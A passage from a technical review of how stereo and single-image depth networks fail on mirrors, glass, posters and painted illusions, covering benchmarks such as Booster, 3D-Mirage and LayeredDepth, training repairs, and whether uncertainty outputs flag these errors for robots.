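Zama Ramirez and colleagues also outlined the materials by hand and sorted them into four classes:

- **Class 0:** opaque, matt surfaces.
- **Class 1:** surfaces such as rough metal, glossy tiles and frosted glass, in which reflected or transmitted objects are unrecognisable.
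- **Class 2:** surfaces such as coloured or textured glass, which distort those objects but leave a resemblance.
- **Class 3:** mirrors and clear glass, in which the objects look almost real.

Booster contains large textureless areas, but its classes do not separate them from textured ones. A white wall belongs to class 0 along with carpets and bookshelves, so the scores do not show how well networks estimate depth on blank walls.

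### Errors before and after fine-tuning

Zama Ramirez and colleagues tested RAFT-Stereo and CREStereo as released, then fine-tuned both on Booster's 228 training pairs and images from Middlebury 2014, an older indoor dataset. The table gives the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 6 pixels, a strict threshold for images about 4,100 pixels wide.

| Material | RAFT-Stereo, before | RAFT-Stereo, after | CREStereo, before | CREStereo, after |
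|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 (matt) | 6.4% | 8.8% | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| Class 1 | 19.4% | 12.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% |
| Class 2 | 47.2% | 26.6% | 34.7% | 21.1% |
| Class 3 (mirrors, clear glass) | 63.8% | 36.3% | 62.1% | 40.0% |
| All pixels | 19.6% | 13.7% | 17.4% | 11.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the share of wrong pixels is about ten times as high on mirrors and clear glass (class 3) as on matt surfaces. Fine-tuning on a few hundred correctly labelled stereo pairs reduces the class 3 share by more than a third but slightly increases the share on matt surfaces. The mean error on class 3 falls further, from 48.7 to 12.3 pixels for RAFT-Stereo and from 53.3 to 18.9 for CREStereo. The fine-tuned networks still get more than a third of class 3 pixels wrong, even in rooms much like those they trained on.

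Fine-tuning helps single-image networks less. DPT's average relative error on class 3 falls from 10.0% to 8.2%, while the error of MiDaS, an older network, rises slightly. Zama Ramirez and colleagues suggest that single-image networks need far more labelled data because they rely on context.

They also compared mirrors with fully transparent surfaces, using CREStereo and DPT. The table gives root-mean-square errors, which depend heavily on the largest errors.

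| Network | Glass, before | Mirrors, before | Glass, after | Mirrors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREStereo (stereo) | 49.9 pixels | 152.8 pixels | 22.4 pixels | 42.4 pixels |
| DPT (single image) | 115 mm | 77 mm | 96 mm | 70 mm |

DPT does worse on glass than on mirrors. CREStereo does worse on mirrors, where its errors are larger but about as frequent. Before fine-tuning, its disparity is off by more than 2 pixels on 81% of mirror pixels and 84% of glass pixels.

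Zama Ramirez and colleagues attribute the large mirror errors to the search range. A stereo network looks for a match only to the left of the pixel's own position in the right image, and they argue that the match for something seen in a mirror can lie to the right. This should not happen with a flat mirror, because its reflection behaves like an object behind the glass. In the worked example, the chair's match lies 16.8 pixels to the left, well inside the range. A concave mirror can place the match to the right, so their explanation may hold for some scenes, but it does not account for why flat mirrors should be so much harder than panes.

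Their explanation for DPT is more convincing. A clean pane shows the background as if nothing were there, whereas a mirror usually shows something that does not fit its surroundings, which makes it easier to recognise from context. Zama Ramirez and colleagues fitted the scale and shift of each depth map to the true depth before scoring it, so the DPT errors are lower than they would be on a robot.

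Booster scores only the depth estimates. It shows that stereo networks are very often wrong on mirrors and glass, but not whether they output low confidence there.

### The NTIRE challenges

Booster is also the basis of a yearly competition at NTIRE, a workshop on image restoration. *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth from Images* (Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for stereo and single-image depth. The stereo test set had 169 pairs, and the baseline was CREStereo without fine-tuning.

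| Stereo entry | Off by more than 2 pixels, glass and mirrors | Off by more than 2 pixels, all pixels | Mean error, glass and mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRC-B | 42.5% | 25.5% | 4.7 pixels |
| Robot01-vRobotit | 45.2% | 30.0% | 5.1 pixels |
| NJUST-KMG | 50.3% | 22.6% | 5.8 pixels |
| weouibaguette | 52.3% | 19.3% | 18.5 pixels |
| CREStereo (baseline) | 59.6% | 35.8% | 24.7 pixels |

The entry with the best score over all pixels was the worst of the four on glass and mirrors, where its mean error was four times that of the best entry. Someone who chose a stereo network for a robot by overall score would therefore have picked the one least suited, of these four, to places with glass doors.

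In the single-image track, the same entry, Lavreniuk, ranked first on both sets of pixels. Its predicted depth was within 5% of the truth for 87.7% of glass and mirror pixels, slightly better than its 82.1% on other materials. On glass and mirrors, the baseline, ZoeDepth, reached 45.2%, two other entries reached about 85%, and the fourth reached 62.7%.

These results are not comparable with the stereo ones, although they look much better. The stereo track measures errors in pixels of disparity, with no correction to the predictions. In the single-image track, the organisers fitted the scale and shift of each depth map to the true depth before measuring the error. Zama Ramirez and colleagues also note that the submitted networks handled an oven door well but still struggled with mirrors and water.

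Largely the same organisers ran a 2026 edition on high-resolution depth of non-Lambertian surfaces. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Single Image Reflection Removal in the Wild* (2026) lists it among that year's challenges.

### Comparing stereo with single-image depth

Stereo and single-image networks use different evidence, so a robot could run both and treat a large difference between their depth estimates as a warning. This works only if the two networks rarely make the same mistake.

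*3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of flat surfaces that appear to have depth. Its 617 test images show 72 real scenes with paintings on walls or floors, printed pictures and video screens. A lidar depth camera measured the true depth. The training images also include mirrors, but the real test images do not, so Yao and colleagues used Booster for tests on transparent and reflective surfaces.

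They also built a network that combines stereo and monocular depth. One branch estimates stereo disparity, and another runs Depth Anything V2 on the left image. A vision-language model helps estimate how reliable the stereo disparity is at each pixel, and the network uses that estimate to combine the two depth maps.

The table gives the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 2 pixels. The Booster images are at a quarter of their full width and height.

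| Method | Pictures, paintings and screens | Booster, transparent regions | Booster, other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 (single image) | 61% | 78% | 47% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 24% | 68% | 13% |
| Fusion by Yao and colleagues | 27% | 57% | 10% |

The comparison should work well on pictures and screens, because the single-image network often outputs the depth of the pictured scene, while stereo matching measures the paper or the screen. But this requires a network that actually uses stereo matching. VGGT, which takes several images of a scene, is wrong on 53% of these pixels, an error rate not far below that of Depth Anything V2. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong reliance on single-image cues.

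Both networks often fail on transparent regions. Since 78% and 68% add up to 146%, at least 46% of the pixels must be wrong in both depth maps. The two wrong depths may still differ, for example if one network outputs the background and the other is only slightly off the pane. With a threshold of 5 pixels, the shares fall to 51% and 47%, which add up to less than 100%, so the errors no longer have to overlap. Yao and colleagues do not report how often both networks agree on the same wrong depth, which is the figure a robot designer would need.

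The fusion network reduces the error on transparent regions from 68% to 57%. In a separate test of its parts, a simpler fusion without the vision-language model was wrong on 68% of pixels, so most of the improvement comes from that model. This suggests that recognising a material as glass helps more than averaging two depth maps. But even choosing perfectly between the two maps cannot correct pixels where both are wrong. Yao and colleagues score only the fused depth, so their results do not show whether the reliability map assigns low values to the remaining errors.

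Stereo and monocular networks are likely to fail together on clear glass. Karim and colleagues point out that, in a basic model of a pane, the scene behind it moves in the image exactly as it would through an open doorway. A second camera therefore adds no evidence of the glass, and both networks have to rely on frames, dirt and reflections to detect it. Zama Ramirez and colleagues show MiDaS failing badly in a Booster scene where a transparent surface covers half the image. A stereo network could match the same background there, and its depth would then agree with that of MiDaS.

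Comparing a single-image network with a stereo network is more likely to reveal an error on a mirror, because DPT's errors on mirrors are fairly small and stereo errors are large. If the single-image network outputs 2 m and the stereo network 5 m, a robot should assume 2 m until it has better evidence. But if the mirror's frame is out of view, the single-image network may also output the depth of the reflected room.

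Fitting the scale of a relative, single-image depth map can also hide its difference from stereo, because a program usually fits the map's scale and shift to the stereo depth itself. If a mirror fills much of the view, the fit pulls the single-image depth towards the depth of the reflection. Yao and colleagues reduce this problem by taking the scale and shift from nearby pixels where the stereo depth seems reliable.

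Liu and colleagues avoid the need for an exact fit by comparing only local changes in depth. Their method, Disparity-Depth Consistency Voting, takes each pixel p and lets every neighbour q cast a vote of 1 or 0. The vote is 1 only if two conditions hold:

- The stereo disparity and the single-image depth map put p and q in the same order, or at least one of them shows no difference.
- The disparity changes little where the single-image depth is steady and changes clearly where it jumps.

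The confidence of p is the average vote. Liu and colleagues use it to choose reliable pixels for training a stereo network. A robot could also use it as a warning, but it could miss errors on mirrors. Suppose the single-image network correctly places a flat mirror at 2 m, while the stereo network predicts the depth of the flat reflected wall, 5 m. If both surfaces face the camera squarely, neither depth changes from pixel to pixel, so every vote in the middle of the mirror is 1. Those pixels get full confidence although the two depths differ by 3 m. The votes fall to 0 only near the frame, where the stereo disparity jumps and the single-image depth does not.

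Depth Anything V2 is also wrong by more than 2 pixels on 47% of ordinary Booster pixels, so a strict threshold on the difference would flag much of a normal room. A loose threshold would miss a pane of glass close to the wall behind it.

Karim and colleagues instead use the second photograph to decide between two explanations of a picture-like region. For each one, they compute where every pixel should appear in the right image and use this to rebuild the left image. They keep the explanation whose rebuilt image better matches the real one. If the two rebuilt images differ by a median of less than 2 grey levels, the method gives no answer. This can happen on a blank patch, where two very different depths produce the same image. They apply this stereo test only to flat pictures and screens, not to glass or mirrors.

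### Uncertainty that a stereo network learns

Some stereo networks estimate their own uncertainty. SEDNet adds a module that predicts uncertainty, and trains it so that the distribution of predicted uncertainties over many pixels matches the distribution of actual errors.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Disparity Uncertainty for Robust and Efficient Stereo Matching*, start from a full probability distribution over disparities. Their network divides the disparity range into bins and assigns a probability p_k to each bin, whose central disparity is d_k. The predicted disparity and its data (aleatoric) uncertainty are the mean and variance of this distribution:

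μ = Σ p_k d_k, U = Σ p_k (d_k − μ)²

If the probabilities depended only on the matching costs in the worked example, the probability on the blank wall would spread evenly over disparities from 12 to 72 pixels, with a standard deviation of about 18 pixels. On the mirror, nearly all of it would fall at 17 pixels, with a standard deviation close to zero. On a dirty pane with half the probability at 14 pixels and half at 42, the standard deviation would be 14 pixels, which is a clear warning. But the predicted disparity would be 28 pixels, or 3 m, where there is neither a pane nor a wall.

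A trained network doesn't have to follow the costs so closely. If its training labels give the true depth of mirrors, it may learn to put some probability on the mirror's own disparity, which would increase the variance. If the labels give the depth of the reflection, training pushes the network to concentrate its probability on the disparity for 5 m.

Cai and colleagues estimate model (epistemic) uncertainty separately. They compare the network's internal features at each pixel with those of the training pixels, and assign high uncertainty where few training pixels are similar. This could flag an unusual material. But a clean mirror reflects an ordinary room, so its features may resemble those of many training pixels, especially if the network has not recognised the mirror's frame.

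Cai and colleagues compared their method with SEDNet on two datasets of real roads (KITTI and DrivingStereo), one of simulated roads (Virtual KITTI), and SceneFlow, a large synthetic dataset. Their method's AUSE, divided by the mean error, is 0.110 to 0.120, compared with 0.134 to 0.169 for SEDNet. The method's 95% intervals contain the true disparity for 97% to 99% of pixels, so they are slightly too wide on average.

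Ranking and coverage are both good, but none of the four datasets is designed to test glass or mirrors, and Cai and colleagues give no separate scores for these materials. Their example images include regions where the error is large but the uncertainty is small. Like AUSE, average coverage can be good even when a model is confidently wrong on a small mirror.

Booster's training set could supply the missing test, since its true depth and material outlines are public. One could run both methods on it without fine-tuning and compute AUSE and coverage for class 3 alone. With the outlines, one could also count the mirror pixels whose predicted depth is far from the true depth but whose uncertainty is low.

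## Single-image foundation models on mirrors, glass and flat pictures

A stereo network can usually measure the distance to a mural because the paint gives it detail to match. A single-image network has no second view, so it can mistake a realistic picture of a corridor for a real one. Mirrors, windows, screens and murals can all lead it to estimate the depth of the scene visible in or through them instead of the distance to their surface. Depth foundation models also make this error, despite their large and varied training sets.

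### Why the error looks like a normal depth map

Training favours the depth that fits best on average over images that look alike. Suppose 100 training images contain almost the same view of a corridor. In 95 of them the corridor is real and its end is 8 m away, and in 5 it is a reflection in a mirror 2 m away. The best single prediction is the median depth, 8 m, if the loss is absolute error, and the mean, 7.7 m, if it is squared error. Both are far behind the mirror, even though all 100 labels are correct. The network can do better only if something else in the image, such as a frame, distinguishes the mirrors from the real corridors.

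The wrong depth map has no holes or noise because a reflected room has the geometry of a normal room. The floor recedes, the walls meet at corners, and the depth jumps at the edges of the furniture. The same map would be correct for a real room, so checking it for smoothness or clean edges will not reveal the error.

Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, show that depth predictions can depend heavily on the surroundings visible in the image. In a street scene with a painted pattern that looks three-dimensional, Depth Anything V2 correctly predicts a flat road. When they crop the image to the painted part, the same network predicts large obstacles. A robot approaching a mirror loses context in a similar way. With a 60° field of view, a mirror 1 m wide fills the width of the image from about 0.9 m away, so the sides of its frame leave the view when the robot is close and most needs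 to recognise the mirror.

### Twelve networks on real mirrors

Karim and colleagues tested twelve released networks on 123 photographs of rooms with mirrors from the NYU Depth V2 dataset. The Kinect camera that recorded the dataset often records unreliable depth, or none, on mirrors, so they took the true depth from hand-corrected annotations.

These annotations come from *Mirror3D* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2021). Annotators outlined each mirror, and a program fitted a plane to the sensor depth around its border, ignoring outliers. An expert then checked the plane against the 3D points and, where necessary, corrected it by choosing three points on the mirror's plane. The result depends on good depth around the border, but the check should catch large errors. Tan and colleagues found mirrors in 96 of the dataset's 464 scenes, so mirrors are common in rooms.

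Before scoring, Karim and colleagues fitted each network's scale and shift to the reference depth outside the mirror, then applied them inside. Fitting over the whole image instead can hide much of the mirror error. Suppose a table 1 m away, a wall 2 m away and a mirror on that wall each fill a third of the image, and a network gets the table and wall right but places the mirror at 5 m. A fit to only the table and wall leaves the mirror at 5 m. A fit to all three, in inverse depth, moves the mirror to 2.4 m and the wall to 1.6 m. This reduces the mirror error from 3 m to less than 40 cm but introduces an error at the wall.

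The table gives the results on these mirrors and on 404 photographs of pictures and screens. The error ratio is the relative error inside the mirror divided by the relative error outside it.

| Network | Mirrors: surface behind the glass | Mirrors: error ratio | Pictures and screens: larger error inside than outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, small | 32.5% | 1.72 | 28.2% |
| Depth Anything V2, base | 30.1% | 2.00 | 32.7% |
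| Depth Anything V2, large | 27.6% | 1.82 | 35.9% |
| Depth Anything 3, small | 59.3% | 2.85 | 68.3% |
| Depth Anything 3, base | 56.9% | 3.38 | 37.1% |
| Depth Anything 3, large | 42.3% | 2.57 | 34.9% |
| Depth Pro | 28.5% | 1.91 | 27.5% |
| MoGe-2 | 22.8% | 2.19 | 22.8% |
| MoGe-3 | 23.6% | 2.09 | 21.8% |
| Metric3D, small | 66.7% | 5.47 | 32.9% |
| Metric3D, large | 32.5% | 0.82 | 29.5% |
| UniDepth V2 | 19.5% | 1.93 | 28.7% |
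| Average | 36.9% | – | 33.4% |

On average, the networks place the first physical surface behind the glass in 36.9% of the mirror photographs. The error is larger inside the mirror than outside it in 69.1% of photographs, so the networks also get some of the remaining photographs wrong.

In each model family with several sizes, the largest network places the surface behind the glass least often. But the newer Depth Anything 3 makes this error more often than Depth Anything V2 at every size.

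Karim and colleagues also ran the networks on 1,433 mirror regions in videos of 30 other scenes, taking the mirrors' planes from a laser-scanned model. Of the predicted surfaces, 35.3% were more than 10% off, which is over 20 cm for a mirror 2 m away. The large Metric3D had the highest share, 74.8%, although in the first test it was the only network with a smaller error inside the mirrors than outside. A good result on one set of mirrors may therefore be a poor guide to results on another. Karim and colleagues call these surfaces confidently wrong because the networks always return an answer, but their count does not take into account any uncertainty estimates the networks output.

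### Prints, posters and screens

The 404 photographs come from the illusion dataset by Yao and colleagues, which supplies stereo reference depth. Karim and colleagues kept only images in which this depth is almost flat inside the picture or screen. They recomputed the depth for one group of monitors because the supplied depth was wrong by about 3 pixels of disparity.

The 33.4% average combines very different results for paper and screens. The error is larger inside than outside for 59.1% of posters and 47.2% of printed sheets, but for only about 12% of monitors. A visible bezel may help the networks recognise a monitor, but they do equally well on average when the monitor fills the frame.

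This measure compares two errors but doesn't record how large either one is. A network that is 1% off outside a poster and 2% off inside it counts as a failure, but one that is 20% off everywhere does not. The median error inside the picture, measured in disparity, was 13.4% for posters and 8.2% for sheets. For a poster 2 m away, a 13.4% error is roughly 25 to 30 cm.

Comparing the depth estimates of several networks does little to reveal failures. Karim and colleagues tested whether the spread of the twelve estimates could identify them, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a larger spread than a randomly chosen success. The spread scored 0.62 on sheets and 0.60 on posters, where guessing would score 0.5. The networks come from seven families but make many of the same errors.

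### Painted illusions and the 3D-Mirage benchmark

Nguyen and colleagues built a larger test, 3D-Mirage, from 468 photographs of chalk drawings, murals and large advertisements that appear to have depth. About 80% are outdoors. They outlined each illusion by hand, excluding any real people or objects in front of it, and made four crops of each photograph that remove some or all of the surroundings.

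The photographs have no measured depth, so the benchmark scores the shape of the predicted surface. The paintings are on flat or gently curved surfaces, where depth should change steadily from pixel to pixel. The second difference, D(x − 1) − 2D(x) + D(x + 1), is zero where the change is steady and large at a false step or bump. The scoring program rescales the depth inside the illusion to a standard range, computes the size of the second differences and derives two scores:

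- **Deviation Composite Score (DCS)** measures false structure. For each photograph and crop, the program adds up the largest 10% of the values in each view, which gives a pair t = (t_full, t_crop). The score is the length of the average pair plus the average length of the pairs.
- **Confusion Composite Score (CCS)** measures how much the amount of false structure changes between the full photograph and the crop. It uses the average of the largest 90% of the values in each view.

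Lower is better for both. In a control test, an image containing an illusion had a DCS of about 861, and an edited version without the illusion had about 54.

Every network had a high DCS, from 460 for the small version of the first Depth Anything to 2,083 for DepthFM, which generates depth maps in a similar way to an image generator. The large Depth Anything V2 scored 995, about twice the first version's 495.

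Because of the rescaling, DCS does not show whether a false bump is 5 cm or 1 m high. It also cannot detect a flat surface in the wrong place. If a network gives a mirror the depth of a reflected blank wall that appears 3 m behind it, the second differences are close to zero and the score is excellent. The benchmark contains no glass, reflections or blank surfaces, so it can only supplement the mirror test.

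Nguyen and colleagues then retrained Depth Anything V2 on most of these photographs. Inside each illusion, training penalises false structure and pulls the depth towards simple surfaces fitted to a ring around the illusion. Elsewhere, it keeps the output close to the original network's. DCS falls from 995 to 59, but partly because training penalises almost the same quantity that DCS measures. On the pictures and screens from Yao and colleagues, which are a more independent test, the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 2 pixels falls from 61% to 27%, close to RAFT-Stereo's 24%.

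### A pane has more than one correct depth

A network that outputs the depth of the wall behind a glass pane is not necessarily wrong, because the correct depth could be that of the glass or the wall. Costanzino, Zama Ramirez and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Depth Estimation for Transparent and Mirror Surfaces* that the choice depends on the task, and that a mobile robot should detect a glass door.

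An obstacle avoider that receives only the depth of the surface behind a glass pane can brake too late to avoid the glass. For example, a drone that flies at 3 m/s and can decelerate at 3 m/s² needs 1.5 m to stop. If a pane is 2 m ahead and a wall is 6 m ahead, the drone can stop half a metre before the pane, provided it receives the pane's depth. If it receives only the wall's depth, it plans to start braking after 4.5 m and hits the pane at full speed.

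The near depth alone also omits the depth of whatever is behind the transparent surface. *SeeGroup* gives the example of a robot taking an item out of a plastic container. The robot needs the depth of the container's surface to avoid hitting it and the depth of the item to pick it up. Similarly, a robot near a glass door needs to know where the door is to move safely and what is beyond it to plan a route.

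*Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass* provides LayeredDepth, a benchmark for the depth of both transparent surfaces and what lies behind them. It has 1,500 photographs of transparent objects, including doors, bottles and ice. Because measuring the depth of every layer was impractical, the labels show which points are nearer than others and which layer each point is on. A network gets a group of four points right only if it puts all four in the correct order, which random guessing would do about 4% of the time.

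On the nearest surface, Depth Anything V2 orders 70.4% of these groups correctly, Depth Pro 69.5% and Metric3D V2 55.1%. The test measures order, not distance, so an error that moves a whole pane back without changing the order of the points does not affect the score.

*SeeGroup* predicts several depths for each pixel, as a curve along the camera ray with up to four peaks, each with a centre and a width. In the earlier example of the pane and the wall, an ideal curve would have peaks at 2 m and 6 m. A robot could use the nearest peak for braking and keep the other for planning. Across all layers, SeeGroup orders 70.1% of the groups of four correctly, compared with 61.3% for an earlier multi-layer method built on the same network. On the nearest surface alone, it scores 72.7% against 65.6%.

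The curve might also serve as a warning, since two separate peaks would suggest a transparent surface and a wide peak would suggest an uncertain depth. The paper describes the curve as a way to represent uncertainty but evaluates only the depths. Training also keeps each peak's width at or above the average spread of depths in the scene, so the widths cannot be read directly as likely errors in metres. If the network misses a clean pane, the curve may have a single peak at the wall and give no sign of the glass.

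### Repairs by training

Most fixes try to teach networks the depth of the nearest surface. The main difficulty is getting labels, because depth sensors also fail on glass and mirrors.

**Repainted images.** Costanzino and colleagues created depth labels for glass and mirrors by painting over them in software. Given a photograph and an outline of each transparent or mirror surface, their program fills the outlined area with a uniform colour and runs an existing depth network on the result. The surface now looks opaque, so the network usually estimates its depth correctly. A single colour can fail, for example white in front of a white wall, so the program uses five colours in turn and takes the median depth at each pixel. The same network is then trained on the original photographs with these depths as labels.

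On Booster, this reduced the mean error on glass and mirrors from 113 mm to 71 mm for the single-image network DPT and from 122 mm to 94 mm for MiDaS. Errors on other materials also fell slightly.

Costanzino and colleagues also tried repainting each image at the time of use, without retraining, but this can correct the depth only if the location of the glass is already known. With hand-drawn outlines, DPT's error fell to 57 mm. With outlines from a segmentation network, it was 111 mm, almost no improvement, and the error over the whole image rose from 75 mm to 98 mm. The network worked poorly on Booster's scenes and sometimes marked too large an area.

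Depth Anything V2, whose teacher network was trained on synthetic data, scores 70.4% on LayeredDepth, compared with 58.9% for the first version. The two versions differ in more than their labels, so synthetic data may not explain the whole gain.

*Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass* offers a cleaner comparison, testing Metric3D V2 before and after further training on 14,800 generated images of indoor scenes. A program randomly made objects in these scenes transparent, and the model was trained on the depth of the nearest surface. This raised the share of groups it got right from 55.1% to 75.2%, so about a quarter were still wrong.

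A model that improves on one kind of surface may not improve on another. Depth Anything V2 does better than the first version on glass but produces about twice as much false structure on 3D-Mirage. Karim and colleagues tested a Depth Anything variant trained for transparent surfaces on a photograph of a poster, and its error was still 2.5 times as large inside the poster as outside.

*SeeClear* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) also repaints the photograph at the time of use, but more realistically. One network finds each transparent object, and an image generator replaces it with a shaded, opaque object of the same shape. An unmodified depth network then processes the edited photograph. The generator learned from synthetic image pairs that show the same object in glass and in an opaque material.

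The shading makes a large difference. On real photographs of transparent objects, SeeClear lowered the root-mean-square error of Depth Anything 3 from 24.0 mm to 21.5 mm. Filling the same outlines with flat colours instead raised the error to 33.1 mm. SeeClear reduced MoGe-2's error more, from 56.8 mm to 26.6 mm.

Wang and colleagues trained the generator on only 11 objects in 10 indoor scenes and left shiny materials to future work. The method also depends on the first network finding the glass. If that network misses a glass door, the depth network receives the original photograph and can make the same mistake as before.

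*GIFT* needs no depth labels, although people still have to outline the target surfaces. Its training set contains 3,268 photographs in 353 groups. Each group shows one window or mirror, photographed repeatedly from a tripod while the things behind it or reflected in it were changed. Training penalises differences in the surface's predicted depth within each group.

A network could avoid this penalty by outputting the same depth everywhere. A second penalty prevents this by keeping the depth outside the surface close to the original network's output. In a test without the second penalty, the depth maps collapsed.

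The table compares the networks before and after each repair. Errors are on transparent or mirror surfaces only.

| Repair | Network | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted labels | DPT | Mean error, Booster | 113 mm | 71 mm |
| Repainted labels | MiDaS | Mean error, Booster | 122 mm | 94 mm |
| Synthetic scenes | Metric3D V2 | Correct groups of four, LayeredDepth | 55.1% | 75.2% |
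| SeeClear | Depth Anything 3 | Root-mean-square error, ClearGrasp | 24.0 mm | 21.5 mm |
| SeeClear | MoGe-2 | Root-mean-square error, ClearGrasp | 56.8 mm | 26.6 mm |
| GIFT | Depth Anything V2 | Root-mean-square error, Booster | 100 mm | 62 mm |
| GIFT | VGGT | Root-mean-square error, Booster | 94 mm | 77 mm |
| GIFT | Metric3D V2 | Root-mean-square error, Booster | 95 mm | 99 mm |

GIFT's result for Depth Anything V2 is the least certain. In a separate test of how to weight the two penalties, the paper reports an error of 246 mm with the weights used for the main results, about four times the error given in those results.

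The unmodified MoGe-2 network also does better than all three repaired networks, with an error of 44 mm on the same Booster images, so choosing a different network can help more than repairing an old one. But Karim and colleagues found that MoGe-2 places the surface behind the glass in 22.8% of mirror photographs.

All the Booster errors in the table were calculated after fitting scale and shift over the whole image, including the glass and mirrors. A repaired network's error of 6 or 7 cm on Booster therefore does not guarantee that a robot's depth estimate for a glass door will be that accurate.

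### Warnings from repaired networks

None of these repairs adds a warning for the surfaces it fails to correct. Costanzino and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and GIFT score their retrained networks only on depth. VGGT already outputs confidence, but GIFT does not test whether that confidence is low where errors remain.

SeeClear comes closest, because it outlines the transparent objects it finds, and a robot could slow down near any outlined area. But an outline doesn't show whether the new depth is right, and glass that the method misses has no outline.

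GIFT could make some errors harder to detect. Before training, a network's depth estimate for a window may change when someone walks behind the glass, and a stationary robot could treat that change as a warning. Training removes such changes even when the resulting depth is wrong.

A separately trained classifier may be able to warn when a depth model is wrong. Karim and colleagues trained one on the internal features of the small Depth Anything V2 to predict which prints, posters and frame-filling monitors the model would get wrong, and it had an AUROC of 0.863. Keeping only the 70% of images that the classifier rated safest lowered the failure rate from 35.0% to 18.7%. The model's features therefore contain some evidence of failure that its depth map does not show, but the test included no mirrors or glass.

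## Confidence in current models: a comparison and an audit

None of the repairs in the last section warns that a depth estimate may be wrong, but a network can also output its uncertainty. VGGT and similar 3D reconstruction networks output a confidence for every pixel, and researchers have added several uncertainty methods to Depth Anything V2. Two large studies compare such outputs with the networks' errors. How their results apply to mirrors depends on what each output measures after training.

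### What the trained outputs measure

For a single pixel, the losses described earlier for predicted variance and native confidence are lowest when the stated uncertainty equals the error. But the network computes its outputs from the image, so pixels that look alike get about the same values even if their labels differ. What counts is therefore the average loss over a group of such pixels. For predicted variance, the average of the Gaussian likelihood loss is

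½ × (M/s² + log s²),

where s² is the variance that the network outputs and M is the group's mean squared error. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives s² = M. The uncertainty s is therefore the typical training error of the group.

Deng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to native confidence. For a group of pixels that look alike and have mean training error m, the average loss is Cm − α log C, where C is the confidence and α is a constant. The loss is lowest where its derivative, m − α/C, is zero, which gives C = α/m. Dividing α by the confidence therefore gives the group's mean training error.

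This expected error has an upper limit. The networks that Deng and colleagues tested compute C as 1 + exp(x), so C is always above 1 and α/C is always below α. Training also divides the scene by the average distance of its points before it computes the error. If α is 0.2, the value that Landgraf and colleagues use for a similar loss, and the points are 4 m away on average, the confidence cannot represent an expected error above 0.8 m. A mirror placed 3 m too far away has an error nearly four times that limit. Low confidence could still mark the mirror as the least accurate part of the image, but it could not show the size of the error.

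### What the labels teach about mirrors

Both outputs measure error against the training labels, which may differ from the error against the first physical surface. In the earlier corridor example, 95 of 100 nearly identical training images show a real corridor that ends 8 m away, and 5 show a reflection in a mirror 2 m away. The table gives the ideal outputs for all 100 images, depending on how the mirrors are labelled.

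| Label on the five mirrors | Predicted variance: depth and uncertainty | Native confidence: depth and expected error |
|---|---|---|
| The mirror, 2 m | 7.7 m, 1.3 m | 8 m, 0.3 m |
| The reflection, 8 m | 8 m, 0 m | 8 m, 0 m |
| None (training skips these pixels) | 8 m, 0 m | 8 m, 0 m |

When labels are wrong or missing, the network outputs no uncertainty for a depth that is 6 m wrong, even at the lowest possible loss, so longer training would not help.

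Correct labels help only a little here. The uncertainty rises to 1.3 m, but it rises equally for the 95 real corridors, so a robot has to reject all of these views or accept the mirrors along with the corridors. The network needs a visible clue, such as a frame, to tell mirrors from corridors. It can then treat the mirrors as a separate group, and its uncertainty for that group will be high if their depth is still hard to predict.

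*Marigold V2* (2026), a single-image depth network, tends to output the depth of the glass rather than of what lies behind it, because one of its synthetic training sets, HyperSim, labels transparent surfaces that way. Further training on labels for the geometry behind the glass cut its relative error for that background from 13.7% to 8.2%. An uncertainty estimate trained on either set of labels would predict error relative to the surface those labels describe, so for collision avoidance the labels have to give the depth of the glass.

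Some evidence suggests that networks learn which objects are difficult. Hillemann, Langendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT*, tested VGGT's confidence on 15 scenes from DTU, a dataset of precisely scanned objects. One scene shows a model house whose windows contain no glass. VGGT's confidence was very low on these windows, although its errors there were only slightly larger than average. Hillemann and colleagues suspect that VGGT learned during training that windows are usually hard to predict.

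This fits the derivation, since the confidence depends on past errors for similar-looking pixels. A real window with a recognisable frame might therefore get low confidence too. *Glass Surface Detection Grounded in 3D Visual Geometry* (2026) reports that VGGT reconstructs the background instead of the pane, so such a warning would be valuable. But a clean, frameless pane looks like an open doorway and would probably get the same confidence as one.

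### When several models share a mistake

Ensembles and dropout estimate uncertainty from how much several depth estimates differ, rather than learning it from the labels. Suppose five models estimate the distance to a mirror 2 m away as 4.9, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.1 m. Their mean is 5.0 m and their standard deviation is 0.1 m, but the error of the mean is 3 m, thirty times as large. All five models share this 3 m error, so it doesn't affect the standard deviation, which measures only how far the estimates are from their mean.

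The models agree because they have the same training data and the same loss. In the corridor example, the best prediction under absolute error is 8 m for every model, whatever its random starting point. Adding more models gives a better estimate of that answer. Dropout predictions vary even less, since every pass uses most of the same trained weights. A large spread is more likely on images unlike the training data, but an image of a clean mirror often looks like an ordinary room.

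Repeated measurements can make the false certainty worse. For example, a mapping program might receive 25 readings of 5 m for a mirror that is 2 m away, each with an uncertainty of 0.1 m. If it treats the readings as independent, it will compute a combined uncertainty of 0.1/√25 = 0.02 m, even though each reading is wrong by 3 m.

Models of different designs sometimes disagree. *Reflection-aware Generative Novel View Synthesis* (2026) reports that DUSt3R, an early 3D reconstruction network, tends to reconstruct a mirror as a hole in the scene. The networks Depth Anything 3 and Pi3 sometimes produce a flat surface and sometimes a hole. If two of five models gave 2 m and three gave 5 m, the standard deviation would be 1.6 m, a clear warning. Their mean, 3.8 m, would still be wrong, so a robot should use the nearest estimate instead.

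How often this happens on mirrors is unknown, but the results for flat pictures are discouraging. Karim and colleagues tested twelve networks, and the spread among the networks' predictions identified failures on printed sheets or posters only slightly better than guessing. When the researchers pooled these with monitors that fill the frame, the AUROC of the spread fell to 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the networks tended to differ slightly more on images they got right.

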